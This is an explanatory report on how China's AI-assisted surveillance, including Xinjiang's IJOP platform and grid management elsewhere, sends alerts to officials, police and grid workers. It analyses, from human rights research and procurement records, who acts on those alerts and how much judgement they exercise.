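# Why China keeps human enforcers in its AI-assisted surveillance and policing

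## The people, the systems and the question

Police forces across China use software that combines records about residents and flags some residents for attention, but a person usually handles the follow-up. One such system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), is used in Xinjiang, the northwestern region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. When a household used more electricity than normal, IJOP sent an alert to an official's phone with the dates and the meter reading. The official had to find out why and pick an answer from a form: the household had bought new appliances, was renovating, farmed, owned power tools with no reasonable domestic use, or had no explanation. The official then chose whether the police should open an "in-depth investigation". Human Rights Watch, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), reconstructed this procedure from the code of the app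 that officials carried.

Flagging people looks easy to automate. Human Rights Watch found that much of the IJOP seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, investigate". But an official still investigated in person, as happens with many police systems outside Xinjiang. The question is why the Chinese state keeps people in this role and what they do that software does not.

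### Who acts on an alert

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and controls the government, the military, the police and the courts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Ministry of Public Security as the main domestic law enforcement agency. Public security bureaus in each province, city and county are the local police. The ministry answers only to the Party and, according to Human Rights Watch, does not have to report its surveillance to any other government agency.

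The Party also has its own body for overseeing police, prosecutors and courts, the Political and Legal Affairs Commission, with a committee at every level of the state. In *'The Sentinel State'*, a 2024 interview with Kuo, the political scientist Minxin Pei called this coordinating bureaucracy unique among dictatorships, including past communist ones. The ministry operates Skynet, a camera network that covers cities and that only the police can use. The commission's local committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, a newer network that watches much of the countryside. Local governments, businesses and residential communities pay part of its cost.

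Pei put the number of uniformed police at about 2 million, or roughly one for every 700 people. Pei estimated from local data that the ministry's domestic security branch, which does the political work, has about 100,000 agents. Relative to population, that is much smaller than East Germany's Stasi, which employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6 percent of the population. At that ratio, China would have 8.4 million secret police. Pei attributes the gap to China's practice of spreading the work among state-owned companies, universities, neighbourhood committees and a large number of informants. The number of people who might receive an alert or act on one is therefore much larger than the police headcount.

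Auxiliary police are contract staff who assist officers without having their full legal powers. Their work extends beyond desk duty. The Star's *China records 12.8% drip in criminal cases* (2026) reports the ministry's count of 210 police officers and 142 auxiliaries who died on duty in 2025. Neighbourhood committees are legally residents' own organisations, but Caixin Global's *China mulls changes to grassroots governance* (2025) reports a long-running complaint that they act as arms of local government and sometimes exceed their legal powers, especially during the Covid-19 lockdowns.

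Grid management divides neighbourhoods into small units and assigns them grid workers, who gather information and handle tasks. In *Grid Management*, Pei collected official figures for 2020 from five provinces (Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Hebei, Guangdong and Shandong) that add up to about 1.2 million grid workers. Pei distrusts such totals because many localities seem to have relabelled existing personnel, including neighbourhood committee staff and, in one district of Suzhou, an auxiliary security force. Adding together the headcounts for these different groups would therefore count some people twice.

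The last group is cadres, officials of the Party, the government or a state body whose usual jobs may not involve policing. From 2014 the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 of them to visit and watch residents regularly, and from October 2016 a second programme required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. This report uses "enforcer" for anyone in these groups who acts on alerts for the state.

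### From paper files to AI

The Party was watching people long before it had computers. Under Mao Zedong, it relied on the work unit, household registration (the *hukou*, which ties a person to a place) and secret political files. Those tools worked as long as people stayed in one place. After 1979, millions moved in search of work, private employers multiplied, and the Party could no longer keep track of people this way. According to Human Rights Watch, the protests of 1989 also convinced the leadership that it needed broader surveillance of a more mobile population.

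The police were badly organised for this. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes how, in the 1980s and 1990s, each department (criminal investigation, economic crime, counter-terrorism and so on) collected its own intelligence and treated it as its own property. Officers threw away information that was of no direct use to their department, or kept it from rival departments. Chinese analysts later derided the result as "small intelligence".

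The ministry's answer was the Golden Shield Project, a nationwide network meant to link police databases and feed command centres. Human Rights Watch dates its launch to around 2000, while Schwarck's account implies 2003. Around the same time (2003, according to Human Rights Watch), the ministry began to adopt intelligence-led policing, a British model from the 1990s that Schwarck describes as a theory of management more than a technology. Officers gather information, analysts turn it into an assessment, commanders use the assessment to set priorities and assign resources, and frontline officers carry out the plan, which produces new information. By 2015, one Chinese analyst reported, 28,000 people worked in the integrated intelligence departments that the ministry had built to run this cycle. The model appealed to the police partly because they were short of staff and hoped to spend less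 time following leads. But it has people at every step, and the software that came later was added to a cycle that already ended with officers being sent out.

AI entered Chinese policing mostly through cameras. Facial recognition was too immature for surveillance when the police were developing Skynet in the mid-2000s, Pei told Kuo, but it was widely available by the time Sharp Eyes began in 2016. In 2017 Meng Jianzhu, then China's security chief, briefed the Party's top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order. The Star's *China's police pledge to build new quality combat capacity* (2024) reports that police chiefs decided at a meeting in January 2024 that local forces would use more big data to support frontline work.

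Language models followed in 2025. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that many local police bureaus had announced that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for risk prediction, dispatch and data analysis. The police of Weiyuan County in Gansu, for instance, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features to help commanders deploy officers. ASPI judged that such uses were still at a fairly early stage.

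It is doubtful how much of the original problem all this has solved. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy responsible for it. They call the turn to AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". If they are right, the departments that would not share their files in the 1990s have survived in some form, and AI is partly a way for the central leadership to work around them.

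### Xinjiang and the Strike Hard Campaign

China's AI-assisted surveillance and policing is most extensive in Xinjiang, which is also where outsiders know most about it. After riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, the government stepped up surveillance and police recruitment there. More violence followed, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014. Since late 2016, under what it calls the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism, the government has subjected the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and tight limits on movement. In 2019 Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps. The detainees had no right to a lawyer, and some were tortured. The authorities also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris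 scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

Beijing, by contrast, presents the campaign as a defence against separatism, terrorism and extremism, and officials have said that their systems target terrorists "with precision". In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials describe the camps in terms of "training" and "deradicalisation", words that ASPI also found in Chinese language models' answers when it showed them pictures connected with the repression.

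The numbers in the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Terrorism arrests and camp detentions are different things in Chinese practice, so the totals need not match, but the higher estimate of camp detainees is more than seventy times the number of arrests. The IJOP app also fits poorly with the claim of precision. Most of the behaviour it treats as suspicious, such as avoiding one's own front door, has no clear link to terrorism, and Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" in only one of the app's feedback forms. The central system might hold criteria that the app does not show, but officials were working from the app.

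The detentions continue. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) describes facilities that are still expanding and are believed to hold hundreds of thousands of people. Yalkun Uluyol, a Uyghur researcher whom SBS interviewed, has counted nearly 30 relatives whom the authorities detained or imprisoned at various times since September 2016. Human Rights Watch, in *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026), judged that the repression amounts to crimes against humanity.

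### What a person does in the loop

Engineers and lawyers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person must act or approve before a system's output takes effect. The phrase obscures the differences between three jobs that person can do: gather data, decide what to do, or use force.

The official who asks about the electricity is mostly gathering data, since the meter reading does not show whether a household is running a new heater or a workshop. The official also makes a narrow decision about whether to refer the household to the police. If the police later detain someone, other people use the force. The checkpoint alerts in the IJOP app divide the work differently. Their code contains three possible instructions for a person whom the system has matched: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately. An officer told to arrest someone immediately is in the loop, but someone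 or something else has already decided, and the officer contributes the ability to seize a person.

The presence of a human is therefore weak evidence that anyone is exercising judgement. The police in Hong Kong, which has a separate legal system from the mainland, say their officers do exercise it. They switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network in November 2026. They told Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, that officers would still review whatever the system flagged and use other methods of investigation before taking further action. That promise is specifically about the job of deciding, and how it works in practice will depend on how often the reviewers disagree with the system and what happens to them when they do.

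### Four explanations

There are four main answers to the question of why people remain:

- The software cannot do the work alone, because it raises false alarms and cannot question a family or take anyone into custody.
- People are there to take the blame, so that when a detention goes wrong, superiors can point to the official who carried it out.
- The alerts test the officials who receive them, since every task leaves a record of who obeyed and how fast.
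- Leaders keep people in place deliberately as a check, because they do not want coercion to run without human approval.

The first and third already have some support. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, contrary to the common view that it makes repression cheaper, faster and more precise. And the IJOP app scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks.

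The four explanations can all be partly true, even of a single visit. The official at the door supplies a fact that the meter doesn't record. When the official submits the form, the app logs their location and identity, so a supervisor can confirm that the visit took place and see who was responsible if the judgement about the household later proves wrong. The official also chooses whether to refer the case, which gives them at least a small chance to stop it there. It is much harder to establish which of these effects the designers wanted, and which were incidental, than to establish the effects themselves.

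### Where the evidence comes from

The inside view of Xinjiang rests largely on material from 2017 to 2019 that reached researchers abroad, including leaked government files and the IJOP app. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the app with the help of the Berlin security company Cure53. The researchers had no password and never connected to the IJOP's servers, so they could read many of the questions officials had to answer but not the answers, and the central system remained "largely a black box". Interviews with former residents fill some of the gap, from the perspective of people the system flagged.

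For later years, and for the rest of China, researchers rely much more on procurement records, the notices and contracts that government bodies publish when they buy equipment. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020 and concluded that coordination among the systems was "partial at best" and their efficacy uncertain. The largest recent study of this kind, Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026), covers Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for the research group C4ADS. It draws on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026). Kondi found that public security bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in these regions and that they are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. Kondi also points out that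 procurement records document the state's own decisions, which testimony and press reports cannot do. But these are decisions to buy, and a contract for a camera platform seldom shows whether officers trust its alerts.

Official media have the opposite weakness, because they describe the systems at work but always favourably. Ji (2026), in *AI-empowered safety*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, credits AI as a main driver of safety in a year when recorded criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent, although the fall alone cannot show what caused it. ASPI, which relies heavily on procurement papers and official announcements, warns that both the agencies adopting AI and the companies selling it have a motive to exaggerate what it can do. Patents call for the same caution. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) describes a patent by police in Fujian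 province for a system that combines acoustic sensors, cameras and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents", the official term for protests and similar unrest, at an early stage. The patent is good evidence of what the police would like to have, but it does not show whether any station runs the system or who would be sent out to the crowd if one did.

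## How an alert in Xinjiang reaches an official

The official's visit to a household about its electricity use came near the end of a process that began at the meter. A computer compared the reading with a figure treated as normal, and a task appeared on the official's phone. Human Rights Watch's 2019 app study describes the official's part in this process, and leaked Party and police documents show more of what happened higher up.

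### How the researchers took the app apart

Anyone could download the app when Human Rights Watch found it in early 2018, so the researchers first had to make sure it was genuine. Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App*, an interview with the lead researcher, Maya Wang, explains how they did this. The app's digital certificate, which works as the developer's signature, matched that of another app on a Chinese government website. The developer belonged at the time to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor that built the IJOP. A person who knew the app also recognised the screenshots.

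With Cure53, they then rebuilt as many screens of the November 2017 version as they could. When a screen did not load, they read its code, which often still listed the menu options. The recovered material is like a set of blank forms, so it doesn't show how often officials had to fill in any of them.

Officials used the app mainly to enter personal data, to report people, vehicles or events they themselves found suspicious, and to receive "investigative missions", which were orders to look into an alert and report back. Only the missions started with an alert, but later alerts could draw on data from the other two functions.

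### Where the data came from

Human Rights Watch (2018) worked out many of the system's inputs from procurement notices that the Xinjiang police bureau had posted since August 2016. Cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, covered places that the police considered sensitive, such as supermarkets and schools. "Wifi sniffers" collected the unique addresses of phones and computers within range. Checkpoints and the visitor registration systems of schools and gated housing also sent in data. Kashgar Prefecture appeared to be one of the first areas to use the system regularly.

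The app revealed more sources of data. Since July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, while equipment at the entrance reads their number plate. The platform therefore received the person, vehicle, place and time of each purchase. Some checkpoints had "data doors", which looked like ordinary identity checks but also collected the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. The platform also drew on electricity and parcel delivery records, although Human Rights Watch could only presume that another system supplied them.

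People collected much of the data. The app had officials record a resident's height, blood type and political affiliation, and choose from a menu where they were collecting the information: on a home visit, in the street, in a political education camp, or while registering someone who travelled abroad or lived elsewhere in China. Local governments reported that at least two other apps, one for home visits and one for migrant workers, fed the IJOP. According to Wang, the authorities had sent more than a million officials across the region. She suggested that these officials were one likely source for entries such as whether a family used its front or back door, though cameras may have contributed. An official who received an alert could therefore be following up on information that another official had entered.

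### The rules that fired

Most of the app's alerts correspond to a condition in the form "if a, then b", which a clerk with enough time could check by hand. This suggests a simpler system than the big data programme CETC announced at a press conference in March 2016, which would collate information on everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. The table gives some of the alerts, with the answers that officials could or had to give.

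| Alert | What set it off | What the official reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual electricity use | Consumption outside what the system treated as normal | New domestic electronics, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, "no explanation", or other |
| Person and vehicle do not match | Someone other than the registered owner bought the petrol | A reason from a menu, and whether the case was suspicious |
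| Vehicle "off-grid" | The system lost track of the vehicle | Outside Xinjiang, unused, under repair, beyond use, lent, sold, or other |
| Identity card "off-grid" | The system lost track of the card | Working or studying elsewhere, on a tour, in hospital, moved, abroad, in criminal detention, in political education, whereabouts unclear, or other |
| "Overdue" abroad | The person had stayed abroad "for too long" | Country, reasons for the trip, contacts there, and whether the activities abroad seemed suspicious |
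| Change of area | The person moved into or out of the place of registration | Date and reason, temporary address, and details of related people |

The identity card menu includes criminal detention and political education among the reasons why someone might have dropped out of sight, so an official could be sent looking for a person whom another part of the state had locked up. Human Rights Watch drew a similar inference from the option "left Xinjiang", reasoning that nobody would need to ask if the IJOP were connected to police systems in the rest of China. Part of the official's job was therefore to combine records that the state already held in separate places. Better data sharing could in principle do that part of the work, but it would not help with the electricity alert, where the official had to find out what was happening inside the house.

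Other rules concerned relationships. One alert, the "Four Associations", covered people linked to the clues of a case, someone on the run, someone abroad or someone under special watch. Another listed categories of "problematic" people, nearly all of which described relatives or associates of somebody else, such as someone with a new phone number or someone who had left the country three days earlier. The forms for these visits called for the names, identity numbers and phone numbers of family members. The answers from one mission could therefore supply names for later ones, so the number of alerts could grow even if nobody's behaviour changed.

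Two fixed lists guided what officials looked for when they talked to someone. The first had 36 "person types" that the authorities considered problematic. One type was people who had gone on the hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, without using the state's organised trips. The researchers learned from an informant that another type, "followers of Six Lines", meant religious scholars whom the authorities regarded as a threat. The second list had 51 suspect internet tools, mostly foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram. It also included virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic and can get around China's internet blocks.

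The platform's central system may have ranked or filtered people with more sophisticated methods that left no trace in the app, and Human Rights Watch could not tell how much it used big data algorithms. But a simple rule with a low threshold produces many alerts, and the app handled them by sending officials to check in person.

### From the phone to the front door

The central system sent missions directly to officers, and Wang described the recipient as a nearby official. A supervisor could also intervene. For people returning from abroad, a user with administrator rights could reassign the case to another official.

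The code contains two made-up messages that show what an alert looked like. In one, a suspect has repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations" and shows strong signs of being religious. The other is a request for the officer to find out whether a named man still lives in Urumqi and to investigate his family situation. Both include an identity number and a phone number, but neither includes a suspected offence, and the first gives no reason for calling the locations inappropriate.

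The app could also map the shortest route for officers on foot or in police cars. In the electricity case, officers at the door could deem a household suspicious simply because it had "no explanation" for its unusual use. The study gives no threshold for "unusual", so a resident could hardly have known in advance that there was anything to explain.

This test makes more sense if the authorities wanted every irregularity accounted for than if they were looking for bomb-makers. Someone hiding a bomb workshop would presumably have an explanation ready, while a family that had left a heater on might not. In a 2017 directive quoted by Human Rights Watch, Chen Quanguo, then the region's Party secretary, demanded surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled".

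Officials at the door did not necessarily know much about the person they were visiting. They could search the app by name, address, identity number or utility account, but needed a superior's approval to open someone's "full profile". More senior officials could see more. In February 2018, a Party secretary in Tekes County demonstrated the system to a superior by picking a household at random, and a technician immediately brought up its coordinates and information about the family.

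The resulting questions could make little sense to residents. Aylin (Human Rights Watch changed the names of everyone it interviewed) said an official called her mother and asked how many years she had had her phone number. Her mother said eleven, but the police told her that she was lying and that it was seven. The app has alerts for phones whose user is not the registered owner, and such a check may have prompted the call. The mother panicked and got a new SIM card using her son's identity card, and two days later the authorities detained them both.

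### What the official could decide

On these forms, officials chose the reason for the irregularity and said whether the case needed to go further. On the electricity form, they had to explain why they were referring a household to the police, but if the family's answer satisfied them, they could, as far as the form shows, close the matter without justifying the decision.

On the form for flagged vehicles, by contrast, the official had to justify ending the checks. These alerts concerned second-hand cars and cars belonging to people on a watch list. The official recorded the driver's details, searched the vehicle for forbidden items and checked the occupants' phones for suspicious software. The official then had to say whether the car needed another round of checks. If it did not, the official had to choose a reason from a menu, such as that the driver had rented the car or borrowed it from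 a relative.

Both forms left a decision to a person, but they made different choices easy. They show that the designers expected some alerts to end with the official's visit, since otherwise there would have been no reason to ask whether the police were needed. They don't show that officials used the freedom they had, particularly since the app also scored them on their tasks.

Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, describes a more automatic system. It says the authorities can flag people as suspicious "often without any human decision-maker involved", and that the IJOP automatically assesses risk and prompts detention, interrogation or re-education. The first claim is consistent with the app, in which a rule about petrol or electricity can flag someone without human review. The second fits what happened at checkpoints better than it fits the investigative missions, where at least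 one visit and one recommendation come between the flag and the police.

### Checkpoints

At a checkpoint, the system "matched" people by their identity card, their face or the identifying numbers of their phone. The officer received an alert with the person's identity, the time and place of the match, and an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

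The instruction to collect information gave the officer the most discretion. The officer recorded on a form whether the person's phone had suspicious content, whether they had applied for leave from their home area, and why they had travelled. The available reasons included "doing business", "going to school" and "no reasonable explanation". The officer also had to record anyone found with the matched person, which again produced new names. Under the second instruction, the decision to stop someone had already been made, although the interrogator might still let the person go. Under the third, the officer on paper had only to decide whether this was the right person.

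Human Rights Watch could not see how often each instruction appeared or who set it. Someone may have reviewed each name before attaching an order to arrest, in which case a human made the decision earlier and out of sight. Or a category on a list may have triggered the order, perhaps without anyone deciding on the individual case.

Two interviews suggest that the officers at the barrier often didn't know either. Nur's family set off the machines when they entered Urumqi after Nur's release from detention. The officers called them in and asked what crimes they had committed and why the system had flagged them. The alert hadn't given the officers a reason, so they had to phone someone at the police station in the family's home area, who explained that the family was on a blacklist because Nur was a foreign national and had been in detention.

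Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre, then moved around freely for the first week after release. Then an orange alarm went off at the entrance to a mall, and the police took Alim to a station. An officer there said that "they update the list every day" and advised Alim to avoid public places. The officer apparently thought the list came from elsewhere and that a local station could do nothing about it.

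### The Party's side of the chain

The app shows messages arriving from a central system but shows little about who ran it. The best evidence on that is a database of police records from Urumqi. The journalist Yael Grauer drew on it to report in The Intercept (2021) that the authorities had been collecting millions of text messages, call records and phone contacts. Grauer then gave the records to ASPI, which combined them with budget documents and other Chinese-language sources in *The Architecture of Repression*. The researchers summarised that study in *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (The Strategist, 2021).

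According to ASPI, the Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission sent "micro clues" to neighbourhood committees and the police in Urumqi. Each reported an irregularity: an unexpected visitor at home, a car that belonged to someone else, a phone call from overseas, or the use of a file-sharing app. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* adds that these went out as push notifications through the IJOP, and that police reports described such acts as "enemy movements" or "important intelligence".

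This was unusual, because the commission does not run its own operations in most of China. But The Japan Times (2021) reported ASPI's finding that the commission's budget and responsibilities had expanded in Xinjiang. Between July 2016 and June 2017, the commission flagged 1,869,310 people in the region for using a single file-sharing app, Zapya, an average of more than 5,000 a day. The total equals about one in seven of Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, though it also included some other residents.

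Alerts went to what officials called the "Trinity", an arrangement in which neighbourhood or village committee officials, police officers and home-visit teams managed each neighbourhood together. During the re-education campaign, they met at least twice a day. At the "morning dispatch" they assigned home visits and investigations, and at the "evening evaluation" they decided what to do about the results, including whether to send anyone for re-education. A neighbourhood committee handed down a three-year prison "sentence" to Anayit Abliz, a teenager whom the authorities had caught using a file-sharing app.

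In the Urumqi records, a local group met in the evening to consider what the visitors had found, and could itself choose detention. From the app alone, it seems that a single official makes a recommendation and the police then take over. ASPI called the neighbourhood or village committee the "principal arbitrator" of re-education. Much of the human judgement therefore took place at a meeting that the flagged person did not attend.

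Human Rights Watch and ASPI disagree about who managed the central system. In 2019, Human Rights Watch wrote that the police bureau did. In 2021, ASPI concluded that the commission did, through a new body called the Counterterrorism and Stability Maintenance Command. The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang* lists this among ASPI's key findings. The two groups may be describing different responsibilities. The police bureau posted the procurement notices, so it probably bought the equipment and may well have run it, while the Party decided who had to act on the results.

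A leaked document from the summer of 2017 supports ASPI on that last point. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) reports what the platform's screening found and tells each prefecture what to do about it. In a handwritten note, Zhu Hailun, a senior official, asks for the bulletin to go quickly to the Party secretaries of the local political and legal affairs commissions "so they can arrange examinations". This route was slower than a push notification. It delivered names in bulk, and local Party officials had to find the people to check them.

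One list in the bulletin contained 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had obtained foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Of these, 637 had entered China since June 2016, and the authorities had established that 75 were still there, including 26 Turkish and 23 Australian citizens. Local officials had to verify everyone's identity "one by one", with the help of groups of ten households that the Party had organised to watch their neighbours. Under the bulletin, if the officials could not rule out suspected terrorism, those who had cancelled their Chinese citizenship would face deportation, while those who had not would first go into "concentrated education and training".

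The local official therefore had a real decision to make, but under a test that favoured detention. The platform named the person and the Party set the consequence, so the official was left to decide whether there was any doubt about them. Nobody had to show that the person was a terrorist. An official who wanted to leave someone alone had to be able to rule out the suspicion, and it is not obvious what evidence would have been enough.

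Some of the people who followed up alerts were ordinary residents investigating their neighbours. The notes to ASPI's study, which appear on China Digital Times, describe another bulletin, from 29 June 2017, in which the Party asked the ten-household groups to help investigate people flagged for using Zapya.

### What is known about the platform in 2025 and 2026

The detailed evidence above is seven to nine years old. More recent sources indicate that the surveillance infrastructure is still operating and that the authorities are still buying equipment for it, but they contain much less information on what happens after an alert.

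C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a study of the data centres behind Chinese surveillance, describes the IJOP in the present tense as one of the platforms that centralise and process data from checkpoints, wifi sniffers and biometric collection in the Uyghur region. C4ADS lists indications of ethnic identity among the triggers. By contrast, Human Rights Watch found that some triggers in the 2017 app concerned religious practice but most were neutral on ethnicity and religion. The rules may have changed since then, or the central system may always have used criteria that officials did not see. C4ADS also found that American and Taiwanese technology was still reaching the surveillance infrastructure, which suggests that the authorities have kept it supplied with hardware.

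Kondi's procurement study is the largest body of recent evidence. According to Tatlow and Feng, 112,077 of its 346,298 records came from Xinjiang and date from September 2020 to April 2025. Another 21,572 came from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also runs businesses and governs more than a tenth of the region's population.

Most of these records have nothing to do with surveillance. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that C4ADS searched them for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged a contract only if it contained at least two, because a single term might turn up in an order for school computers. In Xinjiang this left 368 contracts, or roughly one for every 300 records. Police bureaus were the listed buyer in only 55 of them, about 15 percent. Kondi's general finding that police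 bureaus are the main buyers can still be right if the other contracts are spread over many different agencies.

The number of contracts is a poor measure of the scale of surveillance. C4ADS warns that the government may not publish the most sensitive contracts, and one contract can cover a single checkpoint or a whole city. The Xinjiang records also begin four years after the first procurement notices for the IJOP, so they don't cover the period when the authorities built it. They are better evidence of what the police and other agencies have added since.

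Tatlow and Feng list common terms from the surveillance system that helped C4ADS find the records, including "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return". The 2017 app had a mission for almost exactly this group, the "overdue" people. The term suggests that officials still use the category, but it does not show that the mission still exists.

More recently, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2026) reports that the authorities have been interrogating Uyghur Australians who visit Xinjiang and pressing them to collect information on Uyghurs in Australia. Nine years earlier, Australians were the second-largest group among the 75 foreign citizens listed in the bulletin as being in China. It is not known whether IJOP alerts now prompt these interrogations. The police could learn who was coming from an ordinary visa application alone.

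Official descriptions of local control appear to have changed more than the practice has. Global Voices' *The normalization of Uyghur repression in the name of 'social governance'* (2026) found that detention facilities have become less visible in state media, which now portray the region as peaceful and prosperous. On 1 March 2026, a promotional article in the state-run Xinjiang Daily described grassroots officials reviewing their work and planning priorities, with references to "volunteer service networks" and Party leadership. The article is not evidence that these officials still receive alerts, but the authorities clearly still want people at neighbourhood level, whatever the software now does.

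## How alerts reach police and grid workers in the rest of China

Outside Xinjiang, cities and even single districts buy their own systems, so an alert can lead to a home visit by many routes. In the two main ones, local governments send tasks to grid workers, and the police send alerts to the officer responsible for a neighbourhood. A grid worker and a police officer may visit the same resident, but they can do very different things there.

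### Grid management since the Dongcheng trial

Grid management began in 2004 as a trial in Dongcheng, a central district of Beijing. According to Sixth Tone's *Is China's Grassroots Social Order Project Running Out of Money?*, officials reorganised the district's 205 communities into 589 grid units and gave each unit a team. Pei says each team had a grid attendant with an assistant, a police officer, a supervisor, a Party branch chief, a judicial officer and a fire warden. The teams settled disputes, enforced regulations, and monitored migrants and offenders serving sentences in the community. Pei puts the smallest grids at 10,000 square metres. At that size, 589 grids would cover less than six square kilometres, far less than the district, so the two sources probably describe different levels of grid.

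The teams also mobilised about 120,000 volunteers, many of them from existing neighbourhood committees. Volunteers in such schemes usually received 300 to 500 yuan a month ($50 to $80) to watch for strangers and report anything suspicious.

The Ministry of Construction soon chose ten more cities for trials, and the Party added 35 in 2010. In 2013 the Party leadership made grid management national policy, and in 2015 it told local governments to cover all central urban areas by 2020. Most places that followed Dongcheng drew their grids by population. A grid in Guangdong had about 1,000 people in 300 to 500 households, and grids in Chengdu averaged 1,400.

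A full team for every grid would have cost a great deal, and the central government provided no dedicated funding. Pei thinks the attendant, or grid worker, may be the team's only full-time member, and in many places even the grid worker is not full-time. In Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, only 3 percent of grid workers were full-time. Grid workers in Hebei reportedly took home 1,500 yuan a month. A district of Quanzhou, in Fujian, put the cost of a full-time worker in the mid-2010s at 36,000 yuan, presumably per year, including benefits and equipment.

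Grid workers' duties vary with local rules. In Shanghai, they inspect manhole covers, fire hydrants and street trees, and report graffiti or illegal building. Jiangsu's rules of November 2020 focus more on control, and workers there register residents, track their movements and help with visits to "key groups", including drug users, released prisoners and people with serious mental illness who have caused incidents. Chonggang, a township in Ningxia, set quotas in 2019. Each worker had to visit at least ten households a week, report at least one incident a week, visit high-priority targets such as drug users weekly, and visit "key petitioners" daily. Key petitioners are people who take complaints to the authorities and whom officials see as troublesome. These visits follow a timetable, so workers would make them even if no system had flagged anyone.

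### From a call or a camera to a visit

A grid task can start with a phone call, a camera, a database or something a worker notices on patrol. The evidence for the steps below comes from different cities, and probably few places have all of them working together.

Residents can dial 12345 for government services and 110 for the police. The city of Nantong, in Jiangsu, issued *Implementing Opinions on Linking the 12345 Hotline and the 110 Police Line* (2023) to carry out a national instruction to connect the two lines so that requests can pass between them. The stated aim is to take requests quickly, sort them accurately and handle them properly.

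A camera alert can reach officials and police without an operator. In Beijing's Haidian district, Pei reports, a grid platform compared pedestrians' faces with blacklists and automatically sent matches to the responsible officials and officers. In Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, the government wanted software that would raise an alarm when a crowd gathered and could pass the alarm up to the district. ASPI found this in a 2023 procurement document, which did not specify what sort of crowd should trigger it.

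Local governments run platforms for handling such reports at the district, neighbourhood and community levels. In Pudong, the top layer is the "City Brain", a district control centre that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste violations. Townships have platforms under it, and communities and villages have their own "micro-platforms".

Alerts end up on the grid worker's phone. *Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2022) describes the app for workers in Shenzhen, which has one screen for tasks and another for collecting data. The worker goes to look, deals with the problem or passes it on, and reports back. Some districts also check where the worker was. In Shanghai's Jing'an district, grid workers wore Bluetooth wristbands that connected to sensors along their patrol routes, so the platform could locate them when they reported a problem.

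Pei judged in 2021 that Haidian, Shanghai and Suzhou were probably exceptions and that grid management was still mostly "labor-intensive and low-tech". Rural grid workers had to report incidents to meet their appraisal requirements, and Pei estimates that 90 percent of their reports were trivial or useless.

### What grid workers may settle

An official slogan is that small matters should not leave the grid and big ones should not leave the community. A grid worker can report a broken street lamp or mediate between neighbours. Jiangsu's rules give grid workers only a supporting role in dealing with crime and with people the police are watching. In Suzhou, grid workers report disputes and crimes to the district's platform and to the responsible police officer at the same time, so the officer doesn't have to wait for someone to forward the report.

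Grid workers have little legal authority. Pei describes them as contractors of neighbourhood or village committees, not state employees, and in 2021 no national law defined their powers. Residents often resisted when grid workers tried to enter their homes. Formally, then, any case that requires searching a home or detaining someone has to go to the police.

Practice has been looser. In a district of Fushun, Liaoning, grid workers reportedly caught two "cult members" handing out leaflets. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, grid workers sealed the doors of people in home quarantine and helped move others to quarantine centres, sometimes by force, according to *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*.

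### The data workers of Shenzhen

Software can flag a resident only if the resident's details are in a database, and in Shenzhen a grid worker often enters them. The city launched its Weaving the Net programme in 2013, largely to keep track of migrants. Zhao and Douglas-Jones report that 10 to 12 million people in Shenzhen were not registered with any government body in 2019. Officials divided the city into 18,000 grids and gave every building its own number. By 2020 they had recruited 16,000 "grid data workers". Each grid was supposed to have a worker, so either some workers covered more than one grid or some posts were empty.

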